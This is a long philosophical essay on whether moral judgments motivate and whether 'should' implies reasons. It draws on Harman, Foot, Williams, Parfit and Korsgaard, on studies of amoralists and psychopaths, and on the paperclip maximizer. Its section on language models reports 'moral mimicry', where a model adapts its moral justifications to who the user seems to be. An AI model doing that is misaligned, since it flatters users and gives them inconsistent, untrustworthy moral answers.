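Smith replies to Brink with an analogy to colour words. A woman blind from birth might have a reliable way of telling what colour things are, such as a device that gives her a different sensation on the skin for each colour. She could then call ripe tomatoes red and grass green as accurately as anybody. Some people would say she has mastered the word "red", and others would say she hasn't, because she has no idea what red things look like. Both sides know she is accurate, so her accuracy doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, amoralists may apply "right" and "wrong" to the same acts as everyone else without having mastered the words. Smith concludes that they try to make moral judgments and fail.

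Critics usually object that the analogy assumes what Smith needs to prove. Visual experience might be necessary for understanding colour words, since colours are how things look, but externalists deny that motivation is necessary for understanding moral words. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) reports that critics find it ad hoc to say that apparent amoralists lack moral concepts, or that they must be speaking in inverted commas.

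Even if the analogy works, it supports the theorist more than it first seems to. When the blind woman says that a tomato is red, she is presumably right, and a sighted person who couldn't see the tomato would have good reason to believe her. A doctor who trusts the theorist's welfare calculations could likewise rely on him when he says that she should choose A.

### Adding conditions

Most internalists now accept that the simple version is too strong. A depressed doctor may judge that she should see her patients yet feel no inclination to get out of bed. Conditional internalists therefore claim that a moral judgment must motivate a person only if that person meets some condition. Björklund and colleagues distinguish three main proposals for the condition: that the person is psychologically normal, practically rational, or morally perceptive.

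If being psychologically normal includes some concern for others, the theorist doesn't meet the condition and can't be a counterexample. He isn't a counterexample to the last proposal either, if being morally perceptive means having a kind of discernment that brings motivation with it. The version that requires rationality is harder to defend in this way, because the theorist may calculate perfectly and pursue his own ends efficiently.

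Smith defends this version. He thinks judging an act right is believing that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. If the theorist believes this about A and still isn't moved, he is irrational by his own standards. But the theorist may instead think that an act is right when it leads to the most welfare, and that this implies nothing about what he would want if he were rational. Smith then has to say that the theorist lacks the concept of rightness. This is hard to accept, because externalist philosophers such as Brink and Peter Railton also deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate rational people, and nobody thinks they don't understand the word "right".

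In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith revises part of his theory. He says that his earlier book gave the wrong answer about whether we can rationally criticise what people want for its own sake, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency. Whether the theorist has a reason to choose A despite his indifference is a further question.

Adina Roskies worries that the condition could make internalism trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then rational people want to do what they judge best by definition. That would be equally true of someone judging which train to take, so we would learn nothing special about moral judgments.

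Some internalists allow a longer gap between judgment and motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor, decides that she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue. She still judges that she ought to help, and she isn't ill or insincere. According to deferred internalism, her judgment counts as moral because it is connected to her earlier judgments, which did motivate her. On a communal version, the connected judgments can belong to other people in her society.

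The theorist might qualify in either way, since he may have cared about people when he was young or learned "should" from people who care. Dreier uses this idea to adapt his own view, so that a speaker's former motives, or other people's, can determine what "right" refers to. To refute deferred internalism, we would need a theorist who had never cared, in a society where nobody ever had. Some externalists say they can imagine this too, but their opponents suspect them of unconsciously assuming that someone in the imagined society is motivated.

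Jon Tresan compares moral judgments to planets. Nothing in a planet's composition forces it to orbit a star, but we don't call something a planet unless it does. Perhaps a belief likewise counts as a moral judgment only if people in the believer's community are generally moved by such beliefs. Two indifferent theorists could then have exactly the same belief, but only the one who lived among people who care would be making a moral judgment. This preserves internalism, but we could then infer very little from it about what goes on in the theorist's head.

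### What other people say about amoralists

Philosophers' intuitions about amoralists may reflect their theories. In a survey of 102 specialists in metaethics, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism. Shaun Nichols therefore asked 26 undergraduates whether John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, really understands that it is wrong, and 85% said yes. But when Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, only 48% said yes (*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, 2014).

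They also thought that the question was a poor test. John has no emotional reaction to hurting people, but he might still be slightly motivated not to do it. In their own scenarios, Anna is buying a phone and has to choose between two that cost the same. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but in most versions she has no inclination whatever to take it. Different participants read different explanations and answered a question about whether Anna understands, believes or *herself thinks* that not taking it is wrong. Between 33 and 88 people answered each version. The percentages who said yes were:

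| Anna | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a different phone, struggles and feels guilty | 85% | 80% | not asked |
| Is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% | not asked |
| Lacks empathy and compassion | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| Is unmoved for no stated reason | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| Uses "wrong" only as most people in her society use it | 51% | 45% | 20% |

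In the first version, which was an attention check, Anna has some motivation, but a stronger desire outweighs it. When she has no motivation, people are more willing to say she believes the act is wrong if something such as a personal crisis explains her lack of motivation. This fits conditional internalism, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The last row describes Hare's inverted-commas use. Only 20% said that Anna herself thinks the act is wrong, compared with 49% for the Anna who lacks empathy, so many people distinguish following other people's usage from making a judgment without being moved. But almost the same percentage in both cases said she *believes* it is wrong. Björnsson and colleagues infer that people can say "she believes it is wrong" of someone who isn't making a genuine moral judgment, and that "yes" answers about the unempathetic Anna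 therefore give externalists little support. They tentatively conclude that most people are internalists. The majority is narrow for the unempathetic Anna, who most resembles the theorist. 54% answered "no" when asked whether she believes the act is wrong, and 51% when asked whether she herself thinks so.

An earlier study, Strandberg and Björklund's *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, had pointed the other way. They gave 176 people, nearly all students, six short scenarios. In the simplest, Anna watches a television programme about a famine and isn't motivated at all to give money. They asked whether it *could* be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give some, and 76% said yes. The figure was 79% both when the scenario added that she was mentally healthy and when it said she was depressed, 60% when she was apathetic and 42% when she was a psychopath. Conditional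 internalists would have expected fewer people to say yes about the healthy Anna than about the depressed one.

These results can be consistent with those of Björnsson and colleagues. Somebody might think that most people who say "that's wrong" without caring are insincere or confused, but that it is possible to mean it and not care. This person could say no when asked whether Anna believes the act is wrong, and yes when asked whether she could believe it. Internalism is a claim about what is possible, so on this point Strandberg and Björklund's question seems the better test. Björnsson and colleagues object that people may think the "could" question is about whether what we know about Anna rules out her having the belief.

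The low figure for the psychopath came mainly from participants who had never studied philosophy, of whom 31 said yes and 58 said no. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that these participants think psychopaths can't make any moral judgments, because they can't empathize. If so, people might refuse to credit the theorist with a moral judgment because he lacks feeling for others, not because he lacks a motive to choose A.

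The question may instead have no single answer. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* traces the whole dispute to an ambiguity in "belief". Thin belief is roughly taking something to be true, while thick belief also involves endorsing it or caring about it. The theorist would have a thin belief that he should choose A, but not a thick one. This distinction would explain why people credit the unempathetic Anna with understanding more readily than with belief.

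### Do psychopaths make moral judgments?

Psychologists have also studied actual people who seem to know right from wrong without caring. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential early study in which James Blair found that psychopathic patients had trouble telling moral transgressions from conventional ones. Most people think hitting someone is wrong even if those in charge allow it, but talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it. Someone who doesn't see the difference may know the rules without knowing what makes some of them moral.

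Later results from Eyal Aharoni and colleagues complicated this. They asked offenders to sort a list of items, after telling them that exactly half were moral transgressions. Psychopathy overall didn't predict worse sorting, although its emotional component did, and intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers. *Psychopaths and blame* argues that the hint made the task easier, and that intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use words. Someone who sorted the items this way could score well while using moral words in inverted commas.

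In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues compared how psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people answered moral dilemmas. All three groups judged harms that require physical contact less permissible than other harms, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched that of the other groups. Cima's group concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Other experiments have found psychopaths more willing to sacrifice one person to save many. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* offers one way to reconcile such findings, by distinguishing what people judge acceptable from what they would choose to do. A meta-analysis cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?* found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

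The dilemmas may miss part of what is different about psychopaths. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any emotional response. When the study separated judgments about causing distress from judgments about causing physical harm, it did find a significant effect of psychopathy.

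*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers that bears more directly on the inverted-commas use of "should". The experimenters asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of society's standards, they should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that people with more of these traits differ both in their personal standards and in what they think society accepts. So they don't seem to differ from other people only in motivation.

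Roskies proposes people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, as a different candidate for real amoralists. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act on their answers, and they don't show the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged pictures. She takes this as evidence that they have no motivation. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that these patients may be motivated after all, or may be using moral words in inverted commas, to mean only what other people call right or wrong.

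Internalists could give this last reply whatever the patients did, so if internalism is a claim about concepts, it is unclear what observation could settle the matter. Jesse Prinz proposes treating it as a claim about human psychology instead, according to *Motivational Internalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Evidence about how people form moral judgments could then count directly for or against it. But internalism would then have less bearing on agents whose psychology isn't human.

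### The economist's "should"

The theorist would have an easier time giving decision-theoretic advice. A decision theorist can tell a paperclip maximizer what it should do without caring about paperclips or thinking them worth having. As in the earlier example, a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips should prefer an even chance of a million to a certain 400,000. But if its utility is instead the square root of the number, so that each extra paperclip matters less to it than the one before, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √1,000,000 = 500 and the certain option is worth √400,000 ≈ 632, so it should choose the certain option.

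In both cases the utility function is a fact about the client. Decision theory rules out preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but it doesn't rule out paperclips as an end. If the theorist advised the machine in this way, he would tell it to choose B, while still holding that morally it should choose A. His advice could be sincere even though he didn't want paperclips, just as a travel agent can sincerely advise a client on how to reach a place the agent doesn't want to visit.

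Economists can run into trouble when they use "should" for both maximizing utility and pursuing one's own values. *Economists, Why So Consequentialist?*, a blog post about how economists talk and how they write for the public, contains an imaginary conversation between a philosopher and an economist. The economist says "Maximize utility!" when asked what we should do, and "Pursue what I value" when asked what an individual should do. When the philosopher asks what happens if these conflict, the economist keeps answering that they rarely will if institutions are good.

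The post argues that the economist holds incompatible views. Consequentialism, in the post's agent-neutral sense, gives everyone the same basic reasons. But if things are valuable only because people value them, then each person has reason to pursue what he or she values, and people value different things. This last step is questionable, because a preference utilitarian can agree that all value comes from what people want and still think that everyone should satisfy as many wants as possible, no matter whose. The economist's two answers don't contradict each other if "We should maximize utility" is a moral claim and "You should pursue what you value" is advice. But someone who holds both still has to decide which to follow when they conflict. An economist who cared only about his own ends could also give the advice sincerely while making the moral claim in the same way as the indifferent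 theorist.

### Does a language model make moral judgments?

A language model that writes "You should choose A" raises the same question as the theorist, but we also don't know whether the model cares about anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, which is the ability to recognise moral considerations and produce judgments that suit the context, from moral agency, which includes acting for moral reasons. This definition of competence doesn't mention motivation, so it suits externalists, who can credit the theorist with competence too. An internalist would say that a system with competence but no motivation produces sentences that only look like moral judgments. The paper warns that high ratings for a model's answers don't show that the model has any moral understanding.

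*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys more internal evidence. People have rated models' moral advice as comparable to that of professional ethicists, or better. Researchers can also tell from a model's internal activity which broad moral concern a text involves, such as harm or fairness. These findings would help show that models represent moral distinctions, which an externalist might accept as a large part of having moral beliefs. They can't satisfy an internalist, because they don't show that the representations motivate anything.

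The survey also reports "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to who the user seems to be. This resembles speaking in inverted commas, and on either view it would count against crediting the model with a judgment of its own. If a model told a utilitarian to choose A and a paperclip enthusiast to choose B, and called each answer the moral one, it would fail the test that the theorist passed when he stood by A against everybody else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises the related problem that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one.

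In the survey, "moral hypocrisy" means that a model's verdicts on particular cases don't fit the general principles it endorses. The theorist's failing is different, because his verdicts fit his principles perfectly. If a model's moral position were consistent, an internalist would still ask whether it acts on what it says, but an externalist could credit it with moral judgments without knowing the answer.

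## Does "should" imply that the agent has a reason?

The theorist who cares about nobody can conclude "I should choose A" and then leave the five patients to die. Suppose his conclusion is a moral judgment and is true. Did he have any reason to choose A? A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates anyone.

Three claims about reasons each look plausible:

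1. If an agent should do something, it has a reason to do it.
2. An agent has a reason to do something only if its own values support doing it.
3. An agent with no concern for people should nevertheless not harm them.

Imagine beings who don't care about people, have nothing to fear from us and have no use for our goodwill. The third claim implies that they shouldn't harm us, and the first that they therefore have a reason not to. The second implies that something they value must support leaving us alone, but we have supposed that nothing does. So we have to give up one of the claims or show that such beings couldn't exist. An ordinary criminal doesn't raise this problem, because he wants to stay out of prison.

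The paperclip maximizer raises the same problem. When it chooses B, it lets people die rather than attacking them, but that distinction doesn't matter to a consequentialist who ranks outcomes by welfare.

### Harman's beings from space

Gilbert Harman gives up the third claim in a 1975 paper, since published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). His argument concerns what he calls inner judgments, which are judgments that somebody should or shouldn't have done something, or that it was right or wrong *of* them to do it. Calling someone evil, a traitor or an enemy is not an inner judgment.

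In Harman's example, intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth. They have no concern for human life or happiness, so the fact that an act would injure us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman finds it odd to say that they should avoid it. We would resist them, and perhaps destroy them, but we would see them as terrible enemies, not as beings who had acted as they shouldn't. He says something similar about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to honour the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager, and he would only be amused if we told him that he shouldn't.

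Harman thinks that "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak because Hitler had put himself beyond the reach of the considerations behind the judgment, not because his acts were so terrible. He contrasts Hitler with Stalin as an admirer might see him, dreading the deaths of millions but going ahead in anguish because the alternative seemed worse. It is much less odd to say that this Stalin shouldn't have done it.

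Harman's explanation is that an inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons for the act and that the speaker endorses them. He thinks these reasons come from the agent's goals, desires or intentions. "Should" then relates an agent, an act, some considerations and some motivating attitudes. It means that, given the considerations and the agent's having those attitudes, the act is supported by the best reasons.

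The attitudes are normally intentions to keep to an implicit agreement that the speaker, agent and audience share. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism* (Sturgeon, 1994) points out that this agreement can't be a promise. Absolutists can also accept that promises create obligations, so that view is hardly relativistic.

On Harman's account, the theorist's "I should choose A" is not a full moral judgment, because the theorist doesn't share the attitudes behind it. It resembles another of Harman's examples, in which someone says that as a Christian one ought to turn the other cheek, but that he intends to strike back.

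The 1975 paper simply assumes that reason alone can't supply a motive. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman 1978) adds that having a conclusive reason for an act means that there is sound practical reasoning that would lead you to decide on it if you knew the facts and were clever and rational enough. The philosopher William Frankena had suggested that "reason" is ambiguous. On his view, a motivating reason might have to fit this description, but a justifying reason is only a reason to *think* that one ought to do something. Harman answers that thinking one ought to do something just is thinking one has reasons to do it. If those were also justifying reasons, the explanation would be circular.

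This answer won't persuade anyone who doubts the first claim, since it relies on it. Harman supports the claim with a point about usage. He grants that the law can oblige us to do things we have no reason to do, but says we wouldn't then say that "legally" we *ought* to do them. Foot's example of the club secretary seems to show otherwise, since the secretary doesn't take back his "should" when the member turns out not to care.

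### Is it odd or only pointless?

In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky agrees that there is something dubious about remonstrating with the gangster, but he thinks this is because it is useless, not because the sentence is defective.

Lomasky compares the gangster with subjects to which "should" really doesn't apply. If a friend runs somebody over, it makes sense for me to tell him he ought never to have done it, even though I may be wrong because his brakes may have failed. It would make no sense to say this to his station wagon. Lomasky puts a man with severe brain damage in the same class as the car. The man strokes a child's hair in a park, frightening the child, and can neither understand nor respond to any complaint about it.

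The gangster is different, because we could say to him, "We all have our jobs to do, so you ought to go and kill Ortcutt." He would understand this and probably agree. Lomasky argues that if "You ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense, then so does its denial. Harman might reply that the original sentence relies on attitudes the gangster has, while the denial relies on attitudes he lacks. But Lomasky points out that this reply assumes the relativist theory that the examples were meant to support.

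He also considers a different listener, a devoted follower of Kant who hates murder but thinks the gangster must keep his promise to his employers. This person would learn something useful from hearing "He ought not to kill Ortcutt." If it makes sense to say this about the gangster, it should also make sense to say it to him.

This seems a good answer for the gangster, but less clearly so for a bare paperclip maximizer. Lomasky lets "should" apply to the gangster because he has some conception of a good, though one flagrantly different from ours, and can recognise that we are pressing moral claims on him. A machine that only predicts and chooses may have no conception of a good, and then the moral "should" might not apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to the station wagon.

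### The invulnerable Martians

Harman later used his beings from space as a test for relativism. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he defines a person's moral framework as a set of moral demands that determines what is right or wrong for that person to do, and that the person has strong reasons to follow. Moral absolutism is the view that a single set of demands applies to everyone and that everyone has strong reasons to follow it. Relativists deny this and hold that an act is right or wrong only in relation to some framework, just as an object moves only in relation to some background.

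The test comes from exchanges he had with students. He asks them to suppose that Martians land on Earth, that no weapon of ours can hurt them, that they don't care about human beings in any way, and that they have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming us. Might it still be true that they morally ought to refrain? The exchanges went in three ways:

- One kind of student says no. It wouldn't be wrong of the Martians to harm people.
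- Another says yes, and adds that the Martians have a moral reason to refrain. Harman reminds the student that they were supposed to have no reason whatsoever. The student withdraws the reason and, when Harman asks whether it can be wrong of them to harm people if they have no reason not to, withdraws the judgment too.
- Another also says yes and also mentions a moral reason. On hearing the reminder, this student replies, "I thought you meant no reason of self-interest," and can't see how the Martians could lack a moral one.

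Harman thinks the first answer strongly suggests that the student is a relativist, and the last answer strongly suggests that the student is not. He is inclined to think that only a relativist could take part in the second exchange.

The question tells students that the Martians have no reason to refrain, but an absolutist in Harman's sense believes that everyone has one. An absolutist student therefore has to imagine something he thinks impossible. If he does, and also thinks that "should" implies a reason, he will say that the Martians do nothing wrong. He then gives the relativist's answer because of what Harman told him to suppose. The student in the last exchange avoided that answer only by misunderstanding the question or by refusing to accept its assumption.

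The test also doesn't account for a student who rejects the first claim, and so says that the Martians ought to refrain, agrees that they have no reason to, and sees no conflict. None of the three exchanges includes this response, and Harman's last question in the second exchange somewhat discourages it. Such a student isn't an absolutist by his definition, but it would be strange to call them a relativist, since they think that one set of demands applies even to Martians.

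A fairer question would describe what the Martians care about and let the student judge what reasons they have. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* objects more generally that Harman hasn't specified his view precisely enough for us to tell whether an untrained person agrees with it.

### Foot and the force of etiquette

Foot rejects the first claim. She accepts that moral judgments apply to people regardless of what they want, but denies that this gives everyone a reason to comply.

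Foot compares morality with etiquette. Etiquette says that we should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this rule applies even to people who think it is nonsense. Yet nobody supposes that they must therefore have a reason to follow it. Kant's followers think morality is different because moral considerations necessarily give everyone reasons. Foot says that people repeat this claim more often than they explain it.

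Foot examines the idea that we "have to" do what morality demands. Sometimes we have to do something because strong men are dragging us, but moral judgments apply only where there is no such compulsion. Sometimes we have to do something because there is a penalty for not doing it, as when a person with a bad cold has to stay in bed, but moral necessity isn't supposed to depend on penalties. A nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted a job, which she could give up. Foot suggests that there may be no further sense of "have to" to find, and that strict moral teaching has left us with a feeling of being bound. People can have this feeling without being bound, just as they can feel as if they are falling without moving downwards.

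On this view, someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty of villainy but not inconsistency. He need not be irrational either. According to Foot, irrational acts are those in which a man in some way defeats his own purposes, and immoral acts often don't do this. Foot agrees that we can correctly use the moral "ought" to say that he *ought* to care about other people, but he can still ask what reason that gives him. She accuses those who rely on the word here of trying to give it a "magic force".

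Many readers find this alarming. Foot answers that Kant was wrong to think people act only from respect for the moral law or for their own pleasure. A charitable man may simply want others to do well, which gives him an unselfish reason to help them. During the siege of Leningrad, she says, only the citizens' shared loyalty stood between the defenders and the Germans, and the defenders weren't troubled that this loyalty was contingent. She thinks we might do better to see ourselves as volunteers in the service of liberty and justice. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020) takes its title from this image. Foot later abandoned the view.

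The image fits the doctor, who has volunteered, but it doesn't explain what is missing in an agent that hasn't. Critics also doubt that morality can be so like etiquette. When we ask what we should do, we usually want to know what there is reason to do. If the moral "should" doesn't imply that there is such a reason, we apparently need another "should" to decide whether to act on it.

### Williams on internal reasons

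Harman and Foot both tie an agent's reasons closely to its own concerns, though Foot also counts the agent's interests. The best-known defence of that connection is Bernard Williams's 1979 essay "Internal and External Reasons". An internal reason is one the agent could reach by sound deliberation from the motives it already has. Williams argued that there are no external reasons, which would apply to an agent whatever its motives were.

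Williams didn't think that we have a reason to do whatever we feel like doing. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He wants to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to. Williams therefore corrects the agent's false beliefs before asking what his motives support. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions as well as desires, and deliberating can include vividly imagining what an act would be like. If a selfish man deliberates properly, he may well find that he has reasons to help people.

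Williams's example of a supposed external reason comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tells him he has a reason to join the army, because his ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist.

Williams's argument against the family goes roughly like this:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist *for* that reason, and it would then help to explain why he did.
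2. The family tradition can't explain this by itself, since it is there whether or not he enlists. He would at least have to come to believe that it gives him a reason, and be moved.
3. If there really was an external reason, he should be able to arrive at the new motive by considering the matter correctly.
4. But deliberation has to start from some motive he already has, and by hypothesis none of them leads there.

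Owen's family might still convert him with a stirring speech, but that wouldn't show that he had overlooked a reason. Williams suspected that talk of external reasons is often bluff. If a man is cruel to his wife and doesn't care, we can call him selfish or brutal without adding that he has a reason to stop.

The fourth step is the weakest. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Williams shows only that a reason must be able to move a rational person. His opponents dispute that all reasoning must start from a desire. If thinking clearly about somebody's pain could by itself produce a motive to relieve it, the pain could be a reason for everybody to relieve it.

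### Parfit, Scanlon and the coherent Caligula

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon reject the second claim. They think the facts about the five patients are a reason for anyone who could save them, including the machine, to do so.

Scanlon starts from Williams's own list of criticisms. He argues that when we call the husband insensitive or brutal, we accuse him of failing to respond to certain considerations, such as his wife's suffering. This failure seems to be a defect only if the husband had a reason to respond to them. Williams could answer that a defect is just a way of falling short of what we want in a husband, so the criticism implies nothing about the husband's reasons.

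In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will feel just as bad as on any other day. If reasons depend on what we care about, he apparently has no reason to choose the slight pain. Parfit thinks the man plainly does have one, and that preferring agony because it falls on a Tuesday is irrational.

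Sharon Street replied in 2009 with a defence of people who are indifferent to their suffering on future Tuesdays. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), on one reading of the case the man's preferences change at midnight, and he then regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that Tuesday. His earlier selves are effectively trying to make his Tuesday self suffer. On this reading, we can criticise him for the conflict among his own attitudes without appealing to a reason that is independent of all of them.

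Street's harder case is Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard imagined as perfectly coherent. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the facts, reasons without error and feels no conflict about what he wants. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people. Objectivists think this refutes her view, since his victims' agony surely counts against torturing them, whatever he wants.

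Street thinks the verdict seems absurd mainly because we picture a human being. A real tyrant would have some wish for affection or some capacity for pity, so his values would support stopping. An agent with neither would be far more alien, and it is less obvious that it would be overlooking anything. This may be right about the paperclip maximizer, which was alien from the start. But an objectivist can reply that the torture is no less horrible for the victims when the torturer is less human, and that their pain was always the reason to stop.

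Street also argues that objectivists cannot explain how we came to know about these reasons. Evolution could have given us quite different values, including approval of infanticide. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) quantifies this worry. If n groups all disagree with one another, and we have no special evidence that ours is right, our chance of being right is at most 1 in n, or 0.1% with a thousand possible groups.

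Dogramaci, who defends moral realism, replies that the argument works only if the groups disagree. On theories of meaning like Richard Boyd's, the infanticidal group might have a different concept from ours and believe something true about a different subject. There would then be no lottery, because our history would have given us concepts we mostly use correctly.

Dogramaci says we can extend this reply to reasons, but the result for Caligula is odd. He may use his word "reason" to think about something else, in which case he makes no mistake about what we call reasons. There is a reason for him to stop, but he could reason perfectly forever and never think about it. Objectivists can accept this, since they hold that the reason doesn't depend on his thinking. Williams would see it as a good example of a reason that isn't really Caligula's.

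### Can agency itself supply the missing value?

Kantians try to keep all three claims by arguing that any agent's values must give some support to leaving people alone. Korsgaard's argument, given most fully in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), is roughly this. We can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and we need a reason to settle the question. We find reasons in our identities, such as being a teacher or a friend. But these identities matter to us only because we are beings who need reasons to act at all. So anyone who acts for reasons must value being such a reflective agent, which Korsgaard calls valuing one's own humanity. She also argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, and that we therefore can't value our own humanity while giving no weight to other people's.

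If this argument works, an agent that harms people for paperclips is at odds with something it already values, even if it has never noticed. The last step is the hardest to defend. Gibbard introduced his coherent Caligula in discussing Korsgaard's view, and it isn't clear what contradiction Caligula falls into if he values only his own agency. He can admit that his victims value their agency for the same reason he values his, and still not care about theirs.

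*Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) describes constitutivism as the attempt to ground norms in what is constitutive of action and agency. Korsgaard's version is currently the most influential. Nobody can ignore the aims and rules of chess while still playing it. Constitutivists think that acting has such aims too, and that acting, unlike chess, is unavoidable.

David Enoch made his objection in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard has shown that every agent must value humanity. A being could answer that it doesn't care about being an agent and is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. To show that it is missing something, we would need a reason to be an agent instead of a shmagent, and we can't get that reason from the rules of agency. The reason would have to apply to the being whether or not it cared about being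 an agent, and constitutivists were hoping to do without reasons of that kind.

Constitutivists often reply that nobody can opt out of agency, because only agents can ask for a reason. Enoch doubts that being unable to leave a game gives us a reason to care about winning it. Other replies don't depend on inescapability. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a further reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

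Even if one of these replies succeeds, it defends only the reasons that agents have. The paperclip maximizer may not be an agent in Korsgaard's demanding sense, because it is outcome-directed but needn't ever ask whether to act on its wish for paperclips. In that case her argument gives it no reason to spare anybody.

### What the consequentialist can say about the machine

Suppose a consequentialist ranks outcomes by welfare and the paperclip maximizer chooses B, so that five people die. Each way out of the puzzle commits the consequentialist to a different verdict:

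| Position | Claim it gives up | Did the machine have a reason to choose A? | Verdict on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman | The third | No | Neither right nor wrong of it |
| Foot | The first | No | Wrong but rational |
| Parfit and Scanlon | The second | Yes | Wrong and, at least on Parfit's view, irrational |
| Korsgaard | None | Yes, if it is a reflective agent | Wrong and irrational |

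A consequentialist who follows Harman can keep the ranking but must limit the usual rule to agents that moral considerations can motivate. Harman still allows us to say that the *action* was wrong, or that such things ought not to happen, because these sentences evaluate an event without implying that the agent had a reason to act differently. On "ought not to happen", he mentions Thomas Nagel's observation that we wouldn't say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people just because the deaths were terrible. We might say it if we thought that the authorities should have evacuated the town. Similarly, "The machine ought not to be letting patients die" may be a criticism of the nurse who could have cut its power.

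Foot's solution requires the least change to a consequentialist theory. A consequentialist can keep the same rule for every agent and say without qualification that the machine should have chosen A, but must add that the machine may reasonably have ignored this, since choosing B defeated none of its purposes.

Parfit's and Scanlon's views allow a stronger criticism, but a consequentialist who claims that the machine should choose A, all things considered, and has most reason to do so must show more than that it has *a* reason to choose A. They must also show that no other reason outweighs the reason to save the patients. This is hard to show when people would have to sacrifice themselves, because Parfit thought they often have sufficient reason to act either way. It is easier in the machine's case because, on Parfit's view, wanting paperclips gives it no reason to make them. It therefore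 has no competing reason unless making paperclips is good for it in some other way.

Calling the machine irrational is a further claim. Scanlon reserves that word for people who fail to respond to what they themselves recognise as reasons. A machine that never saw the patients' deaths as a reason against anything would be making a serious mistake, but it wouldn't be irrational in his sense. For Parfit, the machine is irrational if it knew the facts that gave it the reason and didn't respond to them.

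## Do ordinary speakers judge alien agents by the same standard?

Many of the arguments so far rest on what sounds natural. Gilbert Harman found it odd to say that his beings from space should leave us alone, but his critics didn't. Philosophers on both sides have often assumed that ordinary people are objectivists about morality, meaning they think that if two people give opposite answers to a moral question, at least one must be mistaken. Researchers have now asked several thousand people such questions, including some about aliens rather like the paperclip maximizer.

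Early experiments seemed to confirm the assumption. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) describes one from 2004 in which John thinks it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred thinks it isn't. About 78% of participants said that one of them was right and the other wrong, rather than that there is no fact of the matter. In another study, every five- and seven-year-old said that only one of two children could be right about whether hitting and kicking are okay.

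Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that participants had been picturing people much like themselves. If one person says January is a winter month and another says it isn't, an American may well think one of them must be wrong. The answer changes once we add that one of them lives in Australia. Perhaps answers to moral questions would change in the same way if the two people were different enough.

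### The Pentars

The team gave questionnaires to 223 philosophy students at Baruch College in New York. Each student read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, but somebody else thinks it is permissible. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of these two judges must be wrong. Their average answer depended on who the second judge was:

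- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college: 5.4.
- A Mamilon, from an invented Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture: 4.4.
- A Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe: 3.2.

The midpoint is 4, so students leaned towards saying that the classmate and the Pentar could both be right. But their answers about the Pentar varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.28.

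The same questionnaire produced a weaker effect among 151 students in Singapore, where the identity of the second judge accounted for about 4% of the variance in the answers, compared with 16% in New York. The team then showed all three versions to 61 psychology students at the College of Charleston. Their average answers still differed (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7), although they could have evened them out if they had thought the difference was a bias.

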